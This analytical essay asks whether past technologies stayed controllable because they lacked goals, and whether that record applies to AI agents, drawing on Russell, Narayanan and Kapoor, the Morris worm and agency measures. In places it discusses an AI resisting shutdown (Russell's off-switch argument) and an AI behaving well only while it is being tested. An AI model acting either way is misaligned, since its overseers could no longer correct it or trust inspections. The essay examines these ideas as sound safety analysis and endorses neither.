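# Were past technologies safe because they had no goals, and does their record apply to AI?

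## The argument that past technologies were safe because they had no goals

People who expect artificial intelligence to stay manageable often compare it with earlier general-purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity and computing. These are technologies that most of the economy uses, that keep improving, and that prompt further inventions. All three remade work and daily life, and people stayed in charge of them. Critics raise the goallessness objection, which holds that past technologies were safe because they had no goals and could not act alone, so their safety is no evidence about AI agents. A steam engine has no aim and does nothing until somebody lights the boiler, whereas critics believe AI systems increasingly have aims and act on their own.

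In this argument, "safe" means that these technologies never caused a loss of control on the scale of a civilisation, in which a system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Boilers burst and live wires kill people, but these accidents are far smaller. The same technologies also made wars far deadlier and polluted air and water across whole continents, but people chose to fight those wars and ran the factories that caused the pollution.

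Whether this record applies to AI depends on the reference class, which is the set of past cases used to judge a new one. An insurer who classes a nineteen-year-old motorcyclist with "people with good eyesight" will quote a different premium from one who classes him with "young motorcyclists", though both descriptions may be true. AI also fits more than one class. It is software, so in a plain sense it belongs with computing, but it also writes and runs programs, which until recently only people did. Transfer here means using the record of one class as evidence about a case outside it, and the critics say it fails for AI.

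Much depends on the difference between a language model and an AI agent. A language model takes in text and computes a continuation. If someone asks it how to repair a faulty program, it returns a suggestion, and nothing more happens until that person acts on it. An AI agent is a model run in a loop with tools, memory and permissions, so that it can take many steps towards a task. The surrounding software passes the model the task and a list of tools. The model returns text that includes a command, such as opening a file. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The agent can therefore edit the faulty program, run the tests, take in the error messages and edit again, until the tests pass or it hits a limit on time or money. The person who set the task may check every step or only the end result.

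How often that person checks is a matter of autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person approving each step. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system reaches the same outcome from varied starting points and despite obstacles. A system can have one without the other. For example, a lawn sprinkler on a timer runs unattended but has no goal. A chess program steers towards checkmate from almost any position, but it makes a move only when somebody asks for one. Agency means goal-directedness and autonomy together, and does not imply consciousness.

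### Who appeals to the record

The most casual version of the argument is that people have raised false alarms about technology before. The venture capital firm a16z points out that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off a moral panic, and regards the fear of AI as another. It adds that fire could burn down entire cities but was also the foundation of civilisation. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar point about weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker put his trust in the "culture of safety in advanced societies".

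The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes both men to disagree with them in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article based on his book *Human Compatible*. He also reports two cruder arguments from articles and conferences. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world, so nobody needs to worry about superhuman AI. The other is that machines have never killed millions of humans, so by induction they never will.

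False alarms are weak evidence because they show that fear is a poor guide to which inventions are dangerous, and a poor guide is sometimes right. The calculator argument seems sillier, but it at least describes a relevant case, in which a machine outperformed people at something and no loss of control followed. Russell thinks the argument hardly merits refutation, so he unfortunately leaves open the interesting question of why the calculators' record should not count.

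### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most developed appeal to the record of past technologies is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They class AI with electricity, computers and the internet, and they intend the title to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they say this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They reject the notion of "AI itself as an agent in determining its future".

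A "normal" technology can still cause a great deal of trouble. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that new technologies normally bring bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, and a period of safety chaos before regulation catches up, as in American meatpacking and coal mining.

Most of the history in the essay is about how fast technologies spread. Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, and both of these from the slow spread of products through firms and institutions. Their main example is electrification. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned the factory's whole layout around the production line and changed how they organised,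 hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the spread of AI to take decades too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on history when they discuss control. Owners of steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants cut corners on safety as long as other people bore the consequences, and stopped when regulation made the owners bear them. Factory workers once did manual labour and now largely monitor machines, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of all jobs will consist of controlling AI.

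The objection that past technologies had no goals applies to only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Electricity's lack of goals does not affect the claim that firms take decades to reorganise, but it does cast doubt on the expectation that people will stay in control in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor do not base that expectation on history alone. They accept that AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, and they argue separately that people can stay in control even so. They leave military AI out of their analysis and present their overall picture as a median outcome, without probabilities.

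In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the thesis more briefly in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They describe a long causal chain between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so individuals, firms and governments have many points at which to intervene. They also argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They say this would hold even if AI systems began to improve their own capabilities, and consider it a very weak claim.

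The following July, Narayanan (2026) added a condition to the claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, he calls the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example of a discontinuity is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which then builds a better one. Narayanan told the audience that he was not losing much sleep over the prospect, and he still thinks that the bottlenecks are external. But his earlier statement was supposed to hold even under self-improvement, so the two versions are not fully consistent.

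Narayanan was more specific in a September 2026 note, where he wrote that people need not approve every task as long as they can oversee the overall process at enough points. "Full RSI", a closed loop of recursive self-improvement, "is where this balance of agency can break", he wrote. He suggested that regulators might do better to target that loop than to set thresholds for computing power.

By the autumn of 2026, AI was speeding up AI research but was not yet carrying out recursive self-improvement (RSI) on its own. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study that the AI company Anthropic commissioned from the evaluation group METR. Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance with coding, "with substantial uncertainty".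 Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong. OpenAI, in a statement that Narayanan quotes with approval, said that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today".

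Narayanan makes this exception because he worries that people would drop out of a closed loop. That is a worry about autonomy, and it brings him closer to his critics than the exception itself does. The critics think the record of past technologies stops being informative with the first capable system that has goals and acts alone, while Narayanan thinks it stays informative until much later, when AI development itself runs without people.

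### The objection in premise form

Written out, the goallessness objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past general-purpose technologies had no goals and could not act alone.
2. This is why they stayed under human control.
3. Advanced AI has goals and acts alone.
4. So the record of past technologies does not transfer to advanced AI.

Someone could accept this whole argument and still think AI safe on other grounds, because the argument removes only one reason for confidence and doesn't show that AI is dangerous. But they could no longer cite electricity's record as evidence that AI is safe.

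The argument depends mostly on premise 2, the claim about why the older technologies stayed under control. Without it, the argument only names a difference between AI and its predecessors, and many differences have no bearing on control. A laptop weighs less than a steam engine, for example, but nobody thinks this affects whether people can control it. For the argument to work, the absence of goals must have helped keep engines and power grids under control. If inspectors, engineers and owners kept them under control instead, they may be able to do the same with AI.

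Both premises about goals need qualification. The past technologies include computing, and some software pursues an objective, sometimes harmfully. Russell's own example is the social-media algorithm that learns to maximise clicks by manipulating users' preferences, with results for democracy that he calls disastrous. In AI, goal-directedness and autonomy come in degrees, and "advanced AI" refers partly to systems that nobody has built yet, so the premise about AI is partly a forecast.

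### Who has made the argument

The historian Yuval Noah Harari comes closest to stating the whole argument. He told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI is "not just another tool. It is an agent" (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). The person holding a knife decides whether to cut salad or kill someone with it, he said, but AI is a knife that can make that decision by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he draws the same contrast with Gutenberg's printing press, which could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it.

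These passages state the premises about past technologies and about AI almost explicitly. The knife example also suggests the link between them, since a tool cannot turn against its user by itself if a person decides every use of it. But Harari talks more about learning and deciding than about goals, so he describes something closer to autonomy than to goal-directedness.

Harari also proposed a different reference class, hired soldiers. He said at Davos that the British king Vortigern invited Anglo-Saxon mercenaries in the fifth century to help him fight the Picts and the Scots. They fought for him, decided that they liked the country, and took it over. If AI agents belong in that class, the record is much worse than electricity's. But the mercenaries arrived with weapons and a wish to stay, and the story can't settle the dispute over whether AI agents will have anything comparable.

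Russell argues that engineers usually build AI to pursue a fixed objective that people specify, and that people cannot specify it completely and correctly. A sufficiently intelligent machine with such an objective will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it would fail at the objective if it were off. This reasoning also gives the objection its best support, since a steam engine has no objective to fail at and so never resists being switched off. Russell does not himself claim that earlier machines were safe because they lacked objectives. His article is about what machines with objectives will do.

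Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, accept the favourable record of past technologies but make an exception for superintelligent AI. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the book's website, they call it "a very unusual case" among technologies. They champion nuclear energy, and they think the world was better off for industrialisation even though London's coal smoke gave many bystanders lung cancer. Calling superintelligent AI unusual is compatible with the goallessness objection, but it isn't enough to credit them with that objection.

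Narayanan and Kapoor's work contains two replies to this argument. The first is that the people who deploy an AI system decide how much agency it has, that is, how far it acts alone. The second is that even an AI agent with goals of its own has only the power that somebody has granted it. Power, the ability to change one's environment, requires access and resources as well as capability, which is what a system can do when given the means and the opportunity. People and institutions act as gatekeepers, granting, limiting or refusing access to money, systems, legal standing and authority.

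## What it means for a machine to have a goal

Whether past technologies lacked goals, and whether advanced AI has them, depends on what counts as a goal. If the definition is loose enough to include a thermostat, some past technologies had goals. If only conscious beings can have goals, it is doubtful that advanced AI has any. The objection that AI differs from past technologies because it has goals needs a definition between these two, one that excludes engines and power grids, includes AI agents, and is relevant to whether people can stay in control.

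### Purpose as feedback

One influential definition came out of the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

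Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, looked only at how an object responds to its surroundings and ignored what is inside it. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. Such behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the object's course when it strays.

They did not think all machines have purposes. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its hands are not moving towards any final position. A person may fire a gun for a purpose, but could just as well shoot at random. A torpedo that steers towards its target does have a purpose, because reaching the target is part of how the torpedo works. They also distinguished levels of prediction. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse will be.

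This definition is attractive because anyone can check whether a machine meets it by watching the machine. But it makes the objection's premise, that past technologies had no goals, false. Steam engines have had governors to regulate their speed since the eighteenth century, and the torpedo already existed in 1943. If feedback is enough to give a machine a goal, people have lived with goal-directed machines for most of the industrial era and kept control of them.

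### Goals as a way of predicting

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways an observer can predict what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physics. The second is to work from its design, as most people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it was set for. The third, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. A chess player takes the intentional stance when they expect the computer to leave a knight alone because the computer would lose a rook by taking it.

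But the stance works on almost anything. Dennett applies it to clams, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician once explained to him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, and this helped Dennett protect his water pump. If being usefully described this way were enough to have a goal, electricity would have one, yet electricity is the objection's standard example of a technology without goals. Dennett had already accepted in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies for explaining and predicting it.

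The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He thinks a goal belongs in an explanation when it shows what varied behaviours have in common and a description of the mechanism would not. An animal, for example, seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and its physiology alone would probably not show what these have in common. A simple thermostat does badly on this test because a single mechanism explains everything it does, so the goal adds nothing.

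Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" explanation lists which output follows which input, and an "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

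where A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals under consideration, and D is the same for devices. They tried it on a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent explanations had four goals to choose from, one for each balloon. The device explanations were tables that give a move for every combination of the last move and the square ahead, and there are about 10^14 of them. Some paths fitted a device better, and others an agent.

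A falling stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since its rule and its goal are about equally short to state. The clearest agent among the examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go at a high level. This network picks moves without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically takes a very long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. This definition supports the objection better because it excludes stones, but it still counts game-playing programs as agents, and those are part of computing's good record.

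### Whether the system would adapt

Someone who judges a system only by its past behaviour may mistake luck for purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper roughly defines agents as systems that would change their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

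Suppose a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. It slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. An experimenter then starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts heading left, its choice depends on where the cheese is. The experimenter can also arrange things so that where the mouse ends up doesn't affect whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it never cared about the right-hand square for its own sake.

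A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say much the same of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the policy it produces generally does not, because training has stopped.

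Today's AI agents are a harder case. The language model inside an agent usually stays fixed after training too, but the agent takes in new information as it works. If a programmer mentions that the usual test command now deletes files, a capable coding agent will normally look for another way to run the tests. This seems to be the kind of adaptation Kenton and colleagues mean, at least within a single task. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) applies a version of their definition to current AI under the name "functional agency". It acknowledges that the AI community's conditions for agency are much looser than those for human agency.

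The objection is stronger under this definition than under the earlier ones, because clocks, steam engines and thermostats would not adapt by themselves. They adapt only if one counts the engineers who redesign them, and people who appeal to the record would readily agree that the engineers did the adapting.

### A measure of goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no, but goal-directedness comes in degrees. Two of the same researchers later worked on a measure. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow Dennett in asking how well a goal predicts what a system does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision it comes to

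MEG = max over β of E[ log p_β(D | S) ] − log(1/n)

D is the decision, S is what the system can observe when it decides, and n is the number of options. p_β describes an imaginary agent that pursues the goal with skill β, choosing each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × u), where u is how well that option serves the goal on average. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. E is an average over what the real system does.

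To score a system against a goal, MacDermott and colleagues imagine agents that pursue the goal with different levels of skill, and find the one that best predicts the system's behavior. The score is how much better that agent predicts the behavior than a random guess does. For a series of decisions, they add up the scores.

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. The best-fitting pursuer does the same, and its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess between two directions gives log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always goes away from it gets the same score, because perfect avoidance is just as unlikely to happen by accident.

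MacDermott and colleagues found that, in a small simulated world, the score fell towards zero as they made the system act more randomly. It also fell when they enlarged the target, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming.

The measure depends heavily on which outcomes the observer thinks to include. Any system that behaves predictably is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very insightful. An observer who never thinks of the system's real goal will get too low a score. The method also requires trying different policies in the system's environment, and the published experiments cover only toy worlds. The measure makes the premise about AI more precise, but it does not yet give a score for the agents people worry about.

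### Five dimensions of agency

Having a goal is only part of agency, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that there is still no widely accepted definition of "AI agent". It works instead with four characteristics from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who think that a system has more agency the more of them it has, especially in combination:

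- **Underspecification** is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to achieve a goal, or makes predictions over a long period.

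To review the scientific literature with a search engine, a person has to type the queries, pick out the relevant papers, read them and write the summary. A more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic.

Of the four characteristics, directness of impact is the closest to autonomy, but Chan and colleagues treat autonomy and agency as different. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. Chan and colleagues say such robots have autonomy but no agency.

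A fifth dimension, useful for questions about control, is whether the system models the people who control it. Such a system has some information about who can stop or correct it, and can use that information when it chooses what to do. The nearest published category is probably situational awareness, which *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists beside goal-directedness among the risks of agentic AI and separately from autonomy. The dimension matters because a machine can't deliberately get around its supervisors without some representation of them. A torpedo may be impossible to recall, but only because it was built without a receiver.

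### The Morris worm

Software could act alone long before anyone built an AI agent. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. It could get in through a flaw in the mail software or in a program that listed a machine's users, by guessing passwords, or through machines that accepted logins from other machines without a password. If one method failed it tried another, and no person approved any of these steps. The usual estimate, which is rough, is that it reached about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. It destroyed no files, but so many copies built up that machines became extremely slow.

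Copies of the worm piled up because Morris made it copy itself one time in seven even when a machine reported already having a copy. He feared that administrators would otherwise fake that report to keep the worm out. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm once he saw how fast it was spreading, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and circulated fixes within days.

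Morris was responsible for the worm and could not stop it, so this was a loss of control, though a short one that other people ended. The case disproves, at least for computing, the claim that earlier technologies could not act alone. But Morris did the thinking about the administrators. The worm only followed a fixed rule that he had written in advance, and it had no way to look for new holes once programmers closed the ones it used.

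### Scoring seven systems

The scores below run from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). They are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could score many of them a point higher or lower.

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Models its controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Power grid | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thermostat | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
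| Homing missile | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Morris worm | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess program | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Current AI agent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A river scores 1 for goal-directedness because its water reaches the sea from many starting points and flows around boulders. It scores no higher because the water never climbs a small rise to reach a longer descent. The power grid's automatic equipment holds the frequency steady and cuts off faulty lines, but people do the planning. A chess program pursues checkmate better than most AI agents pursue any goal, but it does so only on the board, and it models its opponent's replies, not its owner.

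The AI agent's score for directness of impact depends on its permissions, and many users still approve some of the steps. It gets a 2 in the last column because language models learn from enormous amounts of text by and about people, including text about how people supervise AI, and because the agent works from its user's instructions. Agents vary a good deal in how well they use this information.

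A homing missile looks similar to an AI agent when compared only on Chan and colleagues' four characteristics. The fifth column separates them, but Chan and colleagues did not propose it, so someone who thinks it unimportant will find the difference between AI and older machines much smaller. The premise about past technologies is wrong if it means that no earlier machine pursued a goal or acted alone, but more plausible if it means that none did both while also modelling the people in charge of it.

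### How long a task agents now complete

Long-term planning is the dimension with the best-known measurements. METR, the evaluation group, estimates a "time horizon" for AI agents, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its later model Claude Opus 4.5. It also estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected an error in its modelling, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

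METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is better read as a lower bound than an estimate. An agent with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so nobody could rely on it for two days' work, and the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs. Still, to succeed at such a task, an agent has to get many interdependent steps right, which earlier software rarely did outside narrow domains such as chess.

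These figures support the claim that AI agents can pursue a goal over many steps. They don't show where the goal comes from, and METR sets the goal in its tests.

### The view that AI has no agency

Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense. He takes agency to imply an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He says AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers add deliberately. When a system fails to serve its purpose, its makers and operators modify it, as they would any tool. Rehak worries that talk of AI agents distracts from the companies and authorities that are responsible.

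This disagreement is partly about words. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, point out that software engineers use "agentic" as a technical term, while philosophers associate agency with intentions and mental states. An AI system could lack agency in Rehak's sense but have it in Kenton and colleagues' sense. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, take roughly this position. They judge agency by observable behaviour and find it in current AI, but grant that the AI's functions still come mostly from outside the system.

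Rehak's argument bears on the objection only if a goal from outside is easier to control, and it isn't clear why it would be. A hired burglar gets his goal from whoever pays him, but he is still a danger to the householder. He may also defy his client by keeping the jewels or silencing a witness. People didn't choose to want food or comfort either. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from an AI company, counts an agent as autonomous if nobody holds a revocable mandate over it, even if its goals originally came from someone else. He also says that most current systems act only after a request, a schedule or some other outside trigger. This limits their autonomy, but a developer can loosen the limit by scheduling the agent to run every hour.

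Determinism is also weak evidence that a machine has no goals. A fully deterministic chess program can beat its author, who can't predict its next move. The program also stores the board position and compares possible moves, so at least some AI systems have an internal representation. Today, operators mostly do modify systems that fail, but that is a claim about who has control, which can't be assumed when the question is whether people will keep control of AI.

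Rehak's argument about responsibility is stronger, and his opponents agree with it. Chan and colleagues "strongly agree" with critics who say that the myth of AI agency hides human decisions and human labour, and they insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from people. But unlike Rehak, they argue for keeping the word, because people who rule out AI agency in advance will not recognise when they are handing over their own agency.

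### The goal that the objection needs

The objection does not require AI to have consciousness or goals it invents for itself, because a system can resist control without either. In Russell's off-switch argument, the machine resists being switched off even though its objective comes entirely from people.

But the objection requires more than feedback, which even thermostats have. A homing missile corrects for its target's movements but would not stop an engineer from disconnecting its power supply. For Russell's argument to apply, a system has to detect that people may stop it, treat this as another obstacle to its goal, and find a way around it that nobody programmed. This is adaptation in Kenton and colleagues' sense, where the things the system adapts to include the people who control it.

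If "goal" has this meaning, steam, electricity and almost all of computing, including the Morris worm, probably had no goals. It also becomes harder to establish that AI has them. The relevant evidence is how AI agents behave when people restrict, correct or switch them off. Working over long periods is not enough, since an agent could work for days on a difficult program and still stop immediately when asked.

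## When a past record says something about a new case

Suppose that engines, power grids and nearly all software had no goals, in the sense that they never adapted to the people in charge of them, and that advanced AI will adapt to them. The objection concludes that the record of past technologies does not transfer to AI, which could mean three things. The record might be no evidence at all about AI. It might be evidence of safety, but weaker than it looks. Or it might be evidence of danger, on the reasoning that if people stayed in control because their machines had no goals, they will lose control of machines that have goals.

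### Arguments from analogy

The appeal to electricity is an argument from analogy. In such an argument, we infer that two cases that are alike in some respects are also alike in another. The familiar case is the source and the less familiar one is the target. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who suggested in 1785 that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. Philosophers call the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy.

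The source is steam, electricity and computing, and the target is advanced AI. The positive analogy, or what they share, includes the facts that firms build and sell all of them and that nearly every industry can use them. The negative analogy, or how they differ, is that AI has goals and the earlier technologies did not, if the objection is right.

Counting similarities and subtracting differences is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because many similarities are irrelevant. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared logic gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. The count also depends on who makes it, since an advocate will look for similarities and a critic for differences.

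The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a better test in 1966. In the familiar case, the known similarities must be causally connected to the feature being inferred. The analogy also fails if someone has shown that the new case lacks the familiar one's essential properties and causal relations. Physicists once made great progress by treating heat as a fluid. Hesse thinks the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids. Bartha finds her test too strict, because which differences are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. He requires a clear connection in the familiar case and no known difference that would break it in the new one.

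Under these tests, someone who cites electricity has to say what kept it under control and why the same thing would work on AI. Pointing out that both are general-purpose technologies isn't enough, because being useful in every industry doesn't explain why a technology stays under control. A critic of the comparison has to show that goals would stop whatever kept electricity under control from working on AI.

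A difference between a past case and a new one can also strengthen the argument from one to the other. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but this strengthens the case for life there then, because cold makes life harder. Some of AI's differences from a steam engine may likewise make it easier to control. For example, a developer can save a copy of an AI system and run it through the same situation a thousand times.

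Analogies are weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, and people tend to use them on subjects they don't yet understand well, as Easwaran notes in a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*. They often show only that an idea deserves investigation. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and wondered whether pointed metal would attract lightning as it did electricity. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one, so he concluded, "Let the experiment be made." The record of past technologies easily supports the similarly modest conclusion that AI might well stay under control. The dispute is about whether it also supports a low estimate of the risk.

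### From rats to people

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a substance on animals. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls it extrapolation, which means applying a causal claim about one population to another that may differ in relevant ways. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, describes his main example. Aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce, causes cancer in rats, and researchers want to know whether it does so in people. The difficulty, which Steel calls the extrapolator's circle, is that researchers seem to need to know how aflatoxin affects people before they can tell whether rats are a good model for people, and by then they would not need the rat studies.

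The appeal to electricity is circular in the same way. Someone would have to know what will keep AI under control before they could know that electricity is a good guide to AI, and by then they would not need the comparison.

Steel's solution is to work out the mechanism in rats step by step, then compare it with the human mechanism at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. This requires some knowledge of the human mechanism, but much less than a complete account. The comparison may reveal what Steel calls a disrupting factor, which blocks every route from the cause to the effect in some part of the population.

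Boiler inspection shows how this could work for technology. An inspector fills a boiler with water at high pressure. If the boiler is weak, it leaks and the owner has to repair it. Regulators could demand tests of AI systems and order developers to fix the faults, so much of this mechanism could carry over. The test is the step most likely to differ. An AI system that models its controllers might recognise a test, which a boiler cannot do, and behave better than usual until it was over. If it did so reliably, this would be a disrupting factor, because inspections would continue but no longer find the faults. Researchers can investigate whether AI systems do this without a complete theory of how to control AI.

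Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique. An economic model may forecast well in the short run but fail to predict the effects of a new policy, because people change how they make decisions in response to the policy. A steam engine's owner responds to regulation, but the engine does not. An AI agent might itself respond, so having goals could be a very important difference when extrapolating from steam engines to AI agents.

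Russo points out that some extrapolations don't compare mechanisms. A randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing how, and doctors still apply the result to other patients. The trial is most convincing when its patients resemble the people who will take the drug. Perhaps people can trust the record of past technologies in the same way, without knowing what produced it, but steam, electricity and computing are not a sample from any population that includes advanced AI agents.

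### The missing comparison

The objection's second premise is that past technologies stayed under control because they had no goals. Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843) describes a way to test such claims, the method of difference. It requires two cases that are alike except that only one has a certain feature. If an effect occurs only in the case with that feature, the feature is the cause or an indispensable part of it. Testing the premise this way would require two general-purpose technologies that differed only in whether they had goals. No such pair exists, because no past general-purpose technology had goals in the demanding sense.

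Mill finds the same gap with the pendulum. The earth is present whenever a pendulum swings, and nobody can remove it to see whether the swinging stops. The sun is present too, so we can't tell from these observations alone which is responsible. Similarly, the older technologies all lacked goals, but they also all needed people to build and repair them. We can't tell from the record which of these features kept them under control, or whether either did. This is a problem both for the critics, who credit the lack of goals, and for anyone who is sure the cause was something else.

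Adding more cases of the same kind, such as the telegraph, the railway and the refrigerator, would not make the list more informative about AI. According to Mill, once people have established their facts and ruled out coincidence, further instances that differ only in immaterial ways add nothing, and a single instance that lacks a feature common to all the others is more useful than any number of them. Control systems, animals and corporations are more useful cases because they pursue goals to varying degrees and people have long experience of living with them.

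### A missing safeguard

Mill also observes that one effect can have several possible causes, so a cause that produced it in one case may be unnecessary in another. A condition is sufficient for safety if everything that meets it is safe, and necessary if nothing is safe without it. Being on a hilltop is sufficient for a house to stay dry when the river floods, but it isn't necessary, because a good levee may keep a house in the valley dry too.

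The objection shows that AI lacks one protection that earlier technologies had, the absence of goals, but it does not show that AI has no other protection. To conclude that AI is dangerous, a critic would have to assume that nothing with goals can be kept under control. An obedient sheepdog is a counterexample, because it has goals and stays under control. The critic could limit the claim to systems more capable than people, but the record of steam and electricity includes no such systems, so the claim would need support from an argument such as Russell's about off switches.

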